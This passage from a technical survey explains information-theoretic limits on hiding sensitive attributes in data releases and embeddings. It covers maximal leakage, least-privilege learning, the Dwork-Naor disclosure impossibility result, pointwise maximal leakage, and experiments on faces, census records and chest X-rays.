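Raising the penalty weight to 5 shrank the gap by more than four fifths and increased the sum of the errors by only 0.02. Income is hard to predict from census records, and the ordinary network's errors already added up to 0.275, more than the 0.197 that full independence would require. The theorem therefore did not force any further loss. It also doesn't explain the last row, where a penalty ten times heavier barely narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points, a loss that probably comes from the training method.

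### When the training data tie the task to the property

The same conflict appears in bits. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that for any Z, Y and A,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

Z cannot contain more information about Y alone than about Y and A together. The information about both is I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A), and the second term is at most H(Y|A), so the leakage I(Z;A) is at least I(Z;Y) − H(Y|A). If the task is to recover X itself, so that Y = X, this inequality becomes the lower bound on the funnel. If the property determines the answer to the task, H(Y|A) is zero, and Z leaks at least as many bits about the property as it contains about the task.

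For weaker links the inequality can be loose. In the clinic H(Y|A) is 0.47 bits, but a perfectly hiding release can keep at most 0.2 bits about profession. A reader of such a release guesses the profession wrong at least 40% of the time. The entropy of a binary variable, in bits, is at least twice the error rate of the best guess, so at least 0.8 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The release with the blanks leaves exactly 0.8 bits.

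Li and colleagues tested methods for removing an attribute from a network's internal features when the attribute and the task are strongly linked in the training data. One test used handwritten digits. Each digit had its own color during training, and colors were random at test time. The less the colors varied within a digit during training, the better color predicted the answer. Earlier papers had reported results only for a color variance between 0.02 and 0.05. Below 0.02, the accuracy of every method fell steeply, and each had a breaking point at which its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a classifier with no bias removal.

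They then tried six methods on face photographs from the CelebA dataset, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the protected attribute was sex. In the most extreme version, they deleted every blond man and every woman who was not blond, leaving 89,754 training images in which hair color and sex coincided. On a balanced test set, the ordinary classifier was right 66.1% of the time, and the six methods scored between 63.2% and 66.8%. The methods barely reduced the information about sex in the features, which was 0.82 bits for the ordinary classifier and between 0.79 and 0.82 bits for the six methods.

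The result was starker on the census records. After the same treatment, every method's features still held an estimated one bit of information about sex, the maximum for a two-valued attribute. All six methods had in effect learned to predict sex instead of income, and each predicted income correctly less than 2% of the time for high-earning women and low-earning men.

These failures mainly show what happens when a sample overstates a link. Li and colleagues' inequality applies to whichever distribution supplies its quantities, which here is the training data. A digit's shape is generally unrelated to its color, but in a training set where every 3 is red, shape predicts color perfectly, so a method that removed all information about color would have to remove shape as well. The six methods mostly kept their accuracy on the training data and left the attribute in place, probably because their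 objectives give accuracy more weight, according to Li and colleagues. More varied data would help, and Li and colleagues suggest adding unlabeled images from outside the training set. No additional data would help in the clinic example, because the link there is a fact about the staff.

### A limit on size as well

Some holders also need the release to be small, to save storage or to disclose less about X in general. Without a hidden property, this is the information bottleneck problem of finding the release that carries the most information about Y among those with I(Z;X) at most R. Asoodeh and Calmon show that if one plots what each possible release carries about one other variable against what it keeps about X, the bottleneck traces the upper edge of the resulting region and the funnel traces the lower edge.

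Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, maximize I(Z;Y) subject to a size limit, I(Z;X) ≤ R, and perfect hiding, I(Z;A) = 0. They define a critical size R*, the smallest at which a perfectly hiding release can be as useful as it would be with no size limit. Above R*, the limit does not reduce utility, and the holder can find the best release by linear programming. Below R*, the limit reduces utility beyond the loss from hiding.

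In the clinic, R* is 0.47 bits, although the release carries only 0.2 bits about profession. The other 0.27 bits are there because male nurses and female doctors get half of the labels but are only 10% of the staff, so the pattern of labels depends on profession and gender jointly. Without the need to hide gender, a 0.2-bit release could carry the same information about profession, so hiding gender more than doubles the size of the release. If the clinic has room for only 0.19 bits, it can blank a random half of the labels. This keeps 0.1 bits about profession and lowers the reader's accuracy to 55%, whereas a release of the same size that did not hide gender could use all 0.19 bits for profession.

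Zhong and colleagues' main contribution is an algorithm for sizes below R*. They prove that it converges, but only to an approximately stationary point, so a better release may exist. They tested it on a source equivalent to the four-person example, with a yes-or-no task. The chance of "yes" was 40% and 20% for the two values in one half, and 30% and 10% for the two in the other. The hiding releases were only slightly less useful than releases from ordinary bottleneck methods. For most sizes, the ordinary releases leaked about as many bits about the hidden half as they carried about the task.

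This source is a favorable case, however, because the natural one-bit release for predicting the task already hides which half the value is in. That release groups the 40% value with the 30% value and the 20% value with the 10% value, so each group contains one value from each half. It keeps 0.039 of the 0.050 bits that the source holds about the task.

Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, study size-limited releases made by a holder who can also see A and Y. Even with that access, a perfectly hiding release can carry at most H(Y|A) bits about the task. They show that a release can reach this maximum if Y determines A and the size limit is at least H(X|A). For example, job titles such as "actress" and "waiter" reveal the person's gender, but the holder can remove exactly that much information and keep the rest.

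### What sets the price

The statistical link between task and property sets the minimum cost, and a better method can only bring a holder closer to it. The CelebA photographs show how much depends on the choice of task. Li and colleagues list how common various features are among the women and men in the dataset, and Zhao and Gordon's theorem turns each pair of figures into the least possible sum of error rates for predictions that are independent of sex:

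| Task | Women | Men | Least sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 66% | 0.3% | 0.66 |
| Big nose | 10% | 42% | 0.32 |
| Wavy hair | 45% | 14% | 0.31 |
| High cheekbones | 56% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Blond hair | 24% | 2% | 0.22 |
| Pointy nose | 36% | 16% | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same photographs and hides the same property, sex, but the loss by this measure is at least three times as large when the task is detecting heavy makeup as when it is detecting pointy noses. If a task were independent of sex and its answer could be determined from the photograph, the holder could publish only the answer and lose nothing.

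When the task is linked to the property, the holder can lower the minimum only by changing the task or the population. Otherwise, the holder must either degrade the answers or give correct ones that reveal something about the property. If the clinic publishes everyone's true profession, for example, a reader can guess gender correctly 90% of the time.

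## Can a release hide everything except the permitted task?

So far, the holder has named one property in advance and protected only that property. The company with the biographies would rather promise that readers can learn professions and nothing else. Checking that promise requires a measure of leakage that covers every attribute a reader might care about.

### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues proposed maximal leakage for this purpose. They consider every attribute A that is a function of the source X, possibly with some randomness added, and ask by what factor the release Z improves the best guess at it. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such factor:

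L(X→Z) = max over A of log₂ [P(best guess from Z is right) / P(best guess without Z is right)].

If a release has a maximal leakage of 3 bits, the attribute it exposes most becomes eight times easier to guess.

There are infinitely many attributes to check, but the maximum has a simple formula:

L(X→Z) = log₂ Σ max P(z|x).

For each release value z, the holder finds the highest probability of z given any source value x, then adds these probabilities over all z. The hospital that publishes only whether each person is a doctor has two release values. Each has probability 1 for some job, so the sum is 2 and the maximal leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person's job reaches this maximum because the release doubles a reader's chance of guessing it, from one in three to two in three, but the same release carries no information about gender.

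One half of the proof shows that no attribute can exceed the formula's value. If a reader guesses a on seeing z, the joint probability of seeing z and being right is Σₓ P(x)P(a|x)P(z|x). Replacing P(z|x) with its maximum over x cannot decrease this sum, and gives P(a) maxₓ P(z|x). Since P(a) is at most the success rate of the best blind guess, summing over z gives the bound.

For the other half, Issa and colleagues construct an attribute that reaches it. Suppose everyone in the hospital holds a numbered ticket. Each job has its own list of numbers, and more common jobs have longer lists, so that all tickets are equally likely. (If the lengths aren't whole numbers, one ticket on a list can be rarer than the others without affecting the result.) A reader who sees z picks the job most likely to produce z and guesses any ticket on its list. The chance of being right rises by exactly the factor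 in the formula.

The formula depends only on which source values can occur and on the release rule, which the holder designed, so the holder doesn't have to estimate how common each value is. Needing that estimate was the main obstacle to proving that embeddings hide a property. Issa and colleagues also show that the measure stays the same for a reader who makes several guesses, who chooses what to guess after seeing the release, or who values some correct guesses more than others.

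Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be far larger. Suppose a release reveals a person's identity, one of a million, with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mutual information with the identity is only 0.2 bits, but its maximal leakage is 13.3 bits because it makes a correct guess about 10,000 times more likely.

The measure assigns much less leakage to properties with few values. A yes-or-no property can never become more than twice as easy to guess, so revealing that someone has a stigmatized disease counts as 1 bit at most. Issa and colleagues point out that revealing the first bit of the person's phone number counts the same. They recommend maximal leakage for passwords and keys, and other measures for cases like the disease.

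The two gender releases compared earlier show the same weakness. The one that adds noise evenly has a maximal leakage of 0.16 bits. The one that states the gender of one person in a hundred has only 0.014 bits. (The variant in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* scores each release value separately instead of averaging.)

### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that every program and every user of a system should have only the privileges needed for the job. Machine-learning researchers later suggested applying this principle to data that people send to online services. Instead of a photograph, for example, a user would send a representation containing only what the service needs for its task. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave the idea its first precise definition, in which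 a privilege is the ability to infer an attribute. (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, use the term differently, for language models that can use only part of their internal computation on a given request.)

If an attribute agrees with the permitted task Y for all but one person in a million, any release that helps readers predict Y helps them predict that attribute almost as well. The obvious definition of hiding everything except Y therefore fails trivially. It requires that the release improve the best guess at any attribute other than Y by at most a factor of 2^γ, where γ is a small number of bits.

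Stadler and colleagues therefore exclude whatever the answer to the task already reveals, which they call the task's fundamental leakage. In the clinic of nurses and doctors, for example, any release that lets readers learn a person's profession also lets them use it to guess gender.

The revised definition compares a reader who knows only Y with a reader who knows both Y and Z. A release satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every attribute A,

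P(best guess from Z and Y is right) ≤ 2^γ · P(best guess from Y is right).

This amounts to limiting L(X→Z|Y) to at most γ, where L(X→Z|Y) is a conditional form of maximal leakage that Issa and colleagues had introduced for readers who have other information. With γ = 0, readers learn nothing from the release beyond the answer. The release may still do harm, since the answer alone can reveal something sensitive.

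### Two trade-off theorems

Both theorems assume that the posterior P(Y|X) is strictly positive, so no input makes any label certain or impossible. Stadler and colleagues consider this realistic when labels are subjective, such as whether a face is smiling, or when the people assigning them make mistakes.

Under this assumption, a release that satisfies the first definition with parameter γ can have at most γ bits of utility for the task. Utility can be either the mutual information I(Z;Y) or the logarithm of the factor by which Z improves the accuracy of guessing Y. The second theorem gives the same limit for the revised definition, so setting aside the fundamental leakage does not raise the limit.

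The first theorem holds because the label Y is a randomized function of X. Y is therefore one of the attributes over which maximal leakage takes its maximum, so L(X→Z) is at least as large as the utility. Removing Y from these attributes doesn't lower the maximum, because the ticket attribute also reaches it. The ticket attribute is different from Y because a ticket determines the source value, whereas a label is assumed to be compatible with every source value.

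For the second theorem, the formula for conditional maximal leakage is

L(X→Z|Y) = log₂ max over y of Σ max P(z|x),

where the sum runs over z and the inner maximum covers only the source values x that are possible given y. Knowing the label can lower the leakage only by ruling out some of those values. Under the assumption it rules out none, so L(X→Z|Y) equals L(X→Z), and the first argument applies again.

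The assumption is stronger than the second theorem needs. Issa and colleagues had already shown that the two leakages are equal if at least one label leaves every source value possible. For example, if every photograph could receive the label "not smiling", the limit holds even if some photographs could never receive the label "smiling".

Perfect least privilege, with γ = 0, is therefore possible only if the release is independent of X, which makes it useless, or if the label is a deterministic function of the input. For example, if the task is to check whether someone is over 18 and X includes the date of birth, the holder can work out the answer and publish only that. A reader who already knows the answer learns nothing from the release.

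The theorems set a minimum for the leakage, and a holder can often get close to it. Issa and colleagues show that a release with k possible values has a maximal leakage of at most log₂ k bits. A holder who publishes one yes-or-no prediction per person therefore leaks at most 1 bit about anything, however detailed the source. The bound is much higher for a representation of hundreds of numbers.

### A label with 1% noise

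The smallest case with a noisy label shows what kind of attribute the second theorem depends on. Let X be a fair bit, let Y equal X except for a random 1% of people, and let the release Z be X itself. For instance, X could be the result of a nicotine blood test that is positive for half of a clinic's patients. Y is each patient's answer when asked whether they smoke, and 1% of the answers contradict the test. The clinic publishes the test results so that others can predict the answers.

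A reader who already knows the patient's answer learns only 0.08 bits on average from the test result. This is I(X;Z|Y), the uncertainty about the test result that remains once the answer is known. But the maximal leakage given Y is 1 bit, because both test results are possible whatever the patient answered, which makes the sum in the formula 1 + 1 = 2. That is more than twelve times the average and the most that any two-valued release can leak.

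Suppose the clinic has 100 counselors. One sees all the patients whose answers contradict the test, and the other 99 share the remaining patients equally. To a reader who knows only a patient's answer, all 100 counselors are equally likely, so a guess is right 1% of the time. A reader who also knows the test result can name the counselor with certainty in the 1% of cases with a contradiction, and guesses correctly one time in 99 in the rest. Overall, this reader is right 0.01 + 0.99/99, or 2%, of the time. The release doubles the chance of a correct guess, which is a gain of log₂ 2, the full 1 bit.

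Making the label more accurate doesn't reduce the maximal leakage unless no answer contradicts the test, in which case the leakage is zero. If only one answer in a million contradicts the test, the chance of guessing an attribute with a million values rises from one in a million to two in a million. The maximal leakage is still 1 bit, although the average extra information is only 0.00002 bits.

Adding noise to the release lowers both the leakage and the utility. If the clinic publishes the wrong result for a random quarter of patients, the maximal leakage falls to 0.585 bits. Readers then predict the answers with 74.5% accuracy instead of 99%, so the utility falls to 0.575 bits.

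There is a good argument that an attribute like the counselor's name should count. The release identifies every patient who gave a false answer, so a clinic that promised to reveal nothing beyond the answers has broken its promise to them. But the reader still names the wrong counselor 98% of the time, and the odds have barely changed for patients who answered truthfully.

The attribute is also unusual because it depends on whether X and Y disagree. Issa and colleagues call their conditional definition conservative because it allows this. They say that restricting attributes to those that depend on X alone appears much harder to analyze in general, but it is easy in this example. A reader who knows only the answer can treat it as the test result and guess any such attribute correctly at least 99% as often as someone who has seen the test. Publishing the test therefore improves the chance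 of a correct guess by a factor of at most 1/0.99, or 0.015 bits. The release has 0.92 bits of utility by mutual information, so the second theorem would be false under this narrower definition.

Whether the narrower definition is reasonable depends on where the label errors come from. If patients are hiding something, a contradiction is a fact about the patient and deserves protection. If the errors are random slips by someone labeling photographs, exposing them seems unlikely to harm anyone.

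### Experiments on faces

The theorems guarantee only that some attribute leaks, which might be as contrived as the counselor's name. Stadler and colleagues therefore tested ordinary attributes on LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs with yes-or-no labels. They chose 12 labels, mostly matters of judgment, and used each in turn as the permitted task and as the hidden property. For each task they trained a small image-recognition network and treated its last-layer representation as the release.

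They then compared two readers, both trained on a separate fifth of the photographs. The first had only the true task label and predicted the hidden property from how often the two occurred together. The second also had the network's representation and used a random forest, a classifier that in this case combined 50 decision trees. They measured extra leakage as the logarithm of the ratio of the second reader's accuracy to the first's. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

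The first reader's results show that fundamental leakage can be unexpected. The labels "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, so knowing only whether a face had been labeled attractive made its gender slightly easier to guess. Stadler and colleagues note that a service could not list every attribute that leaks this way. They suggest testing for the most sensitive ones and telling users the results.

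For each of the 12 tasks, extra leakage about at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility for its own task. The network trained to recognize smiling made it easier to tell whether a person had the label "white", and the one trained to recognize oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

The researchers then retrained each network to hide its leakiest attribute, using gradient reversal, which penalizes a network for features that help predict a chosen attribute. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every case another attribute's leakage still exceeded the network's utility. Stadler and colleagues call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

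They found similar results with a larger network, with earlier layers, and with the gradient updates that participants share when they train a model together. They also found them with a different kind of network trained on 5.2 million Texas hospital records. They then applied another censoring method to a network that predicted income from census records. Two of the four attributes they tested (age, education, race and sex) leaked more than the network's utility.

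A random forest is unlikely to be the best possible reader, so the true leakage is probably higher than these figures. But leakage can easily exceed utility on some tasks, because utility is measured against always guessing the more common label. If 90% of faces share a label, even perfect predictions have a utility of only 0.15 bits, while the leakage of an evenly split attribute can reach 1 bit. There is stronger evidence that readers could infer traits such as race and gender beyond what the task label revealed, and that censoring one attribute did not protect the rest. The networks were also trained mainly for accuracy, so the experiments don't show how little a release designed to minimize leakage would reveal.

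### Narrower promises

Stadler and colleagues suggest getting around their result either by looking for tasks where the assumption about labels fails or by protecting a smaller class of attributes, such as those an efficient procedure can identify from the data. They concede that the second option gives up the promise to reveal "nothing else". They also point out that their measure is already weaker than local differential privacy, which implies least privilege.

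Changing how the reader's guesses are scored often leaves the worst-case leakage unchanged. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022) let the reader's reward be a function of the probability of guessing correctly. They proved that the worst-case leakage over all attributes still equals maximal leakage if the function is concave, starts at zero and has a finite positive slope at zero. Only the slope near zero matters because the worst-case attribute can be arbitrarily hard to guess.

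*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) measures how much a release reduces the expected number of guesses a reader needs. If the release is a fair bit that is blank half the time, this measure gives 0.42 bits, lower than the 0.58 bits given by maximal leakage. The paper gives no formula for the general case.

Restricting the attributes makes a larger difference. Cung, Shkel and Issa (2024), in *Binary Maximal Leakage*, consider only yes-or-no functions of the source, and extend many of their results to functions with k values. They prove that processing a release further still cannot increase its leakage under the restricted measure, which keeps other standard properties too. Cadir and Shkel (2025), in *On the Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy & Binary Maximal Leakage*, study how much utility is possible when a release must satisfy both local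 differential privacy and a limit on binary maximal leakage, including for releases that are sometimes blank.

The blood-test example shows how much such a restriction can help, even if attributes may still depend on both the test and the answer. A reader who doesn't see the test can assume that every answer is truthful, which lowers the chance of a correct guess by at most 0.01. That reader can guess an attribute with k values correctly at least 1/k of the time. The extra leakage is therefore at most log₂(1 + k/100) bits, which is 0.03 bits for yes-or-no attributes, 0.14 bits for attributes with ten values and 1 bit for attributes with 100 values.

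For yes-or-no attributes, then, the clinic could publish the test results with 0.92 bits of utility and only 0.03 bits of extra leakage. Yet the release would expose every patient who gave a false answer. This exposure counts as only 0.015 bits because it raises the accuracy of guessing whether a patient answered truthfully from 99% to 100%.

Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, go back to protecting a single known secret, but keep the comparison of guessing chances and assume the worst about how common each possible dataset is. They show that their measure can be zero for a release whose maximal leakage is as large as possible. In a test on a real table of data, hiding the secret by grouping similar values preserved more utility than a method designed to limit maximal leakage.

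A holder with several secrets can treat them as one property with many values. The ceiling of H(X|A) then applies to the whole list, and hiding ten yes-or-no properties lowers it by at most 10 bits. But the release has to be independent of the whole combination, not just of each property separately. The release that groups female nurses with male doctors, and female doctors with male nurses, hides gender and profession separately, but anyone who knows a person's profession can work out their gender from the release.

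## What if the reader already knows something?

A release that hides a property perfectly can still expose it to a reader who has side information, as happened with the mixed pairs of nurses and doctors. The smallest example needs three bits. Let the release Z and the hidden property A be independent fair coin tosses, and let the side information W be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. This operation is called XOR and written W = Z ⊕ A. Neither Z nor W alone gives any information about A, but a reader who has both can compute A exactly as Z ⊕ W.

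In terms of mutual information,

I(Z,W;A) = I(W;A) + I(Z;A|W) = 0 + 1.

Perfect hiding makes I(Z;A) zero, but it puts no limit on I(Z;A|W), the information that the release adds for someone who already has W.

W could itself be a release. If one hospital publishes Z and another publishes W, the two releases together reveal A, even though each hides it perfectly on its own. A proof that Z is independent of A therefore doesn't guarantee that A stays hidden when Z is combined with other data, including data not yet published.

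A holder who knows what W is can protect A by making Z independent of the pair (A, W). Since I(Z;A,W) = I(Z;W) + I(Z;A|W), both terms on the right are then zero, so a reader who knows W learns nothing more about A from Z. This lowers the most information about X that the release can keep from H(X|A) to H(X|A,W), which is zero in the four-person example with profession as W. A weaker condition is that Z be independent of A among people with the same W, and this would let the holder publish everyone's profession. Both conditions require a list of what readers know, which a holder who publishes to the world doesn't have.

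### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict definition of disclosure for official statistics. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Data Disclosure* (Fienberg, Makov and Sanil, 1997), under this definition a disclosure happens whenever a release lets someone determine a value about a known individual more accurately than they could without it. Fienberg and colleagues noted that this covers even people who never supplied any data. They thought disclosure was impossible to avoid altogether, since almost any release provides some information about the people in it, so they aimed to limit it.

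Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved the impossibility as a theorem and traced it to side information. They illustrate this with a parable about the radio host Terry Gross. Suppose exact height is sensitive, and a statistical office publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark alone reveals little, but if the published average is 66 inches, the person learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, whether or not the office ever measured her.

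### The theorem

The general version replaces the average height with a utility vector, U, which is a string of yes-or-no answers to questions about the database. A user should be able to learn most of these answers from the release but could not have predicted them without it. A privacy breach is any string that passes a test fixed in advance, such as "this is the salary of someone in the database". Everyone, including the reader and the holder, knows the distribution from which the database came.

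Dwork and Naor then compare two parties. One has the release and W, and the other has only W. In the simpler case, where the release reveals U in full, the theorem assumes the following about a secret A that is n bits long:

- The min-entropy of U is at least 3n + t, where t is a safety margin.
- The database contains a secret of this length with probability at least 1 − γ.
- A reader who has the release but no side information can produce a breach with probability at most μ.

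The last assumption means the release protects the secret from ordinary readers. Under these conditions, there is some W that is nearly useless on its own but exposes the secret to anyone who also has the release.

Whoever prepares W starts by computing U from the database and choosing a random seed s. A strong extractor then turns U and s into a string r of n bits. An extractor is a function that distills nearly uniform bits from a longer string that is merely hard to guess, and "strong" means that the result looks random even to someone who knows the seed. The side information is

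W = (s, A ⊕ r).

A reader who learns U from the release can recompute r and cancel it, which leaves A. A reader with only W sees a seed and a string that looks like noise. The gap between their chances of success is at least 1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2⁻ⁿ), where δ is the extractor's deviation from perfect randomness. A margin of t = 2 log₂(1/δ) is enough. For a 20-bit secret and a deviation of one in a million, U needs about 100 bits of min-entropy, so a table containing the answers to a hundred unpredictable yes-or-no questions is sufficient.

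The factor of three is there because U and the secret may be related. If knowing the secret made U too easy to guess, someone could guess the secret with probability 2⁻ⁿ and then use it to guess U. They would guess U correctly more often than its min-entropy allows.

The theorem still holds when noise is added to the release, as long as the answers stay mostly right. Two noisy versions of U would give different strings r, so Dwork and Naor switch to a fuzzy extractor, which uses an error-correcting code and a short public hint to produce the same r from any version close enough to the original. Because the hint might itself reveal something about the database, whoever constructs W runs the release procedure privately and computes the hint from the simulated output, so the hint reveals no more than the release would. This version requires more entropy, with the length of the hint replacing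 the margin t. If secrets are easy to find in the database, the attack also takes little computation, so a limit on computing power would not stop it.

The construction resembles Shannon's cipher, with r as the key. But in a public release, the useful content is the key, and every reader has it.

### How contrived is the reader?

Dwork and Naor call the adversary in their proof "arguably contrived" and warn against concluding that limiting disclosure isn't worth trying. Whoever writes W has to know both the secret and what the release will contain, and could simply tell the reader the secret.

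The parable is harder to dismiss, because a person who had met Gross and spent some time in Lithuania could make the remark about her height without knowing a single measurement. Side information like this, which relates an individual to a group, is common. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible W, and one contrived W is enough to prove that. The proof doesn't address how much a typical reader would learn.

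Dwork and Naor avoided this problem by settling for a weaker guarantee, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's participation can change the output.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

A later reply keeps the comparison between what a reader believes before and after seeing the release, but changes what counts as a secret. It relies on the variant of maximal leakage from *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, which gives each release value z its own score:

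L(X→z) = log₂ max P(x|z)/P(x),

where the maximum runs over the values x. When the hospital with three equally common jobs publishes "doctor", the probability that the person is a doctor triples, so that value leaks 1.58 bits. "Not a doctor" raises the other two probabilities by half and leaks 0.58 bits. Averaging the factors, 3 and 1.5, by how often each value occurs gives 2, which is the maximal leakage of 1 bit from before.

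The separate scores show leaks that the average hid. In the release that states the gender of one person in a hundred, the value "woman" leaks one bit when it appears. However, the holder must now know the distribution of X, because the same value leaks more if it is rarer. If a release is computed from X without randomness, the value z leaks log₂(1/P(z)) bits.

Side information can raise or lower this number. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* gives an example with three linked bits in which one release value makes some attribute 1.2 times easier to guess for a reader who doesn't know W. The factor rises to 1.25 for a reader who knows that W is 1, and falls to 1.11 for a reader who knows that W is 0 and so has less left to learn.

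A release satisfies ε-PML if none of its outputs leaks more than ε bits. No processing by a reader can break this guarantee. Processing can break a looser version, which tolerates a small probability of outputs above the limit. In one example, five sixths of the outputs leak 0.26 bits and the rest leak 2 bits. If a reader merges each high-leakage output with a low-leakage one, every output of the resulting release leaks 0.42 bits.

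### Which features deserve protection?

In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) divide the features of a database by their min-entropy. An analyst who knew the true distribution could predict a low-entropy feature without access to the data. One example is the average height of ten thousand women, suitably rounded. They regard such features as facts about the population and allow a release to disclose them. They protect high-entropy features, such as the first row of the table, which depend on who is in the data.

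They also define disclosure narrowly. A release discloses a feature if some release value leaves a reader certain of it, or arbitrarily close to certain. Their first theorem is that a feature disclosed to one reader is disclosed to all, as long as every reader initially gives each possible source value a nonzero probability. This is because a release value rules out the same source values for every reader, even if their starting beliefs differ.

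The main theorem is that a release satisfying ε-PML under the true distribution discloses no feature whose min-entropy is above ε. Without seeing the release, the best guess at such a feature is right with probability less than 2^(−ε). No release value raises that probability by more than a factor of 2^ε, so it stays below 1. By the first theorem, readers with mistaken beliefs can't become certain either, even if the holder doesn't know what those beliefs are.

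Saeidian and colleagues also prove a counterpart to Dwork and Naor's result, showing that whenever a release discloses a feature, it discloses another with lower min-entropy. In the hospital, "doctor" determines a person's job, which has 1.58 bits of min-entropy. Relabeling a random half of the technicians and nurses as doctors creates a new feature. "Doctor" determines this feature too, and its min-entropy is only 0.58 bits. Dwork and Naor would consider it a secret exposed by a useful release, but Saeidian and colleagues consider it easier to predict than what the holder had already decided to publish.

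The same reasoning applies to Gross's height. Anyone who knew the true distribution of heights in Lithuania could have worked out her height from the remark, so publishing the average is not a breach. It is also not a breach if an insurer learns from a large medical database how often smokers develop lung disease and then raises the premium of Bob, a smoker.

Saeidian and colleagues accept the theorem. A reader who knows how Gross's height compares with the average Lithuanian woman's, but doesn't know that average, does learn her height from the release, which is what Dalenius wanted to prevent. They give up his goal for predictable features and keep a version of it for the rest.

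The disagreement is about how predictable useful output is. Dwork and Naor need it to be harder to guess than the secret, since otherwise it could not supply the key. Saeidian and colleagues think someone who knows the distribution should be able to predict a good estimate. Real statistics can fit either description. If each of 10,000 people is equally likely to be a woman or a man, the exact number of women has about 7 bits of min-entropy, and fifteen unrelated counts like this together have enough for the 20-bit secret above. Publishing each count as a percentage rounded to the nearest ten points would remove nearly all of that min-entropy, so a holder who takes this view has a reason to publish rounded figures.

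Some exact answers are safe by this standard. Saeidian and colleagues consider questions such as whether a database contains more than a certain number of women. For 200 people who each have even odds of being a woman, the answer to "more than 50?" is yes in all but about one in two trillion databases, and a yes leaks practically nothing. But a "no" would leak about 41 bits, and ε-PML has to hold for every possible answer.

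The theorem has two larger gaps. The first is that only certainty counts as disclosure, as Saeidian and colleagues acknowledge. With ε at 3 bits, a feature with ten equally likely values is protected, but a reader's chance of guessing it could rise from 10% to 80%. The second is that the theorem covers only readers who have not already ruled out any of the source's possible values. Suppose the source is two fair coin tosses and the release is the first of them. The release leaks 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits of min-entropy, so the theorem guarantees that no such reader becomes certain of the pair. But a reader who already knew the second toss, and so had ruled out two of the four possible values, does become certain.

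### When the reader knows the label

The most common side information is Y, the answer to the permitted task. A firm that receives embeddings to predict professions will often have the professions of the people it trains on, and a hospital that gets X-ray embeddings to detect collapsed lungs usually has its own patients' diagnoses.

A holder might therefore want the release to be independent of A overall and also among people with the same label. If Y has two values and is linked to A, only a useless release can do both. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of people with Y = 1 in the two groups of A. If Z is independent of A within each label, its distribution in group a is a mixture of its distributions for the two labels:

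P(z|A=a) = P(z|Y=0) + πₐ · [P(z|Y=1) − P(z|Y=0)].

If Z is also independent of A overall, the left side is the same for both groups. Subtracting one from the other gives

0 = (π₁ − π₀) · [P(z|Y=1) − P(z|Y=0)].

Since Y and A are linked, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so the bracket must be zero. The release then has the same distribution for both labels and carries no information about Y.

In the clinic of nurses and doctors, the best release that perfectly hides gender labels every male nurse but leaves eight in nine female nurses blank. A reader who knows that someone is a nurse can therefore tell from a blank that the person is a woman, and four in five nurses are blank. The release carries 0 bits about gender on its own, but it leaks 0.27 bits to a reader who knows the profession.

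The proof only works if Y is binary. When the hospital publishes whether each person is a doctor, the release hides gender overall. It also hides gender within each job, because the release is determined by the job. With three jobs, a release can satisfy both conditions and still be useful.

He and colleagues, who prove the binary result, argue that a holder who has authorized a task should choose hiding within labels. By authorizing the task, the holder accepts whatever the label reveals about A, like the fundamental leakage that Stadler and colleagues set aside. This choice is reasonable when readers are entitled to the label, but wrong when the holder wants to conceal the link between the label and the property.

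### The linear version

Methods that protect only against linear readers face the same conflict. Such a method makes the average release equal in the two groups of A, so that the covariance of Z and A is zero. He and colleagues split this covariance into a part within labels and a part that runs through the label, which must cancel:

(1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of people with Y = 1. Among people with label y, c_y is the covariance of Z and A, ρ_y is the share with A = 1, and m_y is the average release. If Y and A are linked and a linear reader can still use the averages to tell the labels apart, the right side is nonzero. At least one covariance on the left is then also nonzero, so a linear reader who knows the label can learn something about A.

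Erasure also harms honest users by a predictable amount. In He and colleagues' X-rays, 88% of the patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, a difference of 0.77. Suppose a linear score separates collapsed from healthy lungs by the same distance in both groups. To make the groups' averages equal, the eraser has to lower tube patients' scores by 0.77 of that distance relative to the others'. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only 0.23 of that distance above a healthy lung without one.

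### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Their main embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They compared LEACE, a linear method that equalizes the group averages while changing the embeddings as little as possible, to a new variant called TC-LEACE.

In TC-LEACE, the holder uses X-rays with known diagnosis and tube status to find the direction in which embeddings differ by tube status, first among patients with a collapsed lung and then among patients without one. The holder then removes both directions, after rescaling the data so that the removal changes the embeddings as little as possible. This gives one fixed transformation that can be applied to new X-rays without knowing the diagnosis. On the data used for fitting, patients with and without a tube then have the same average embedding within each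 diagnosis, but the link between tubes and collapsed lungs remains visible.

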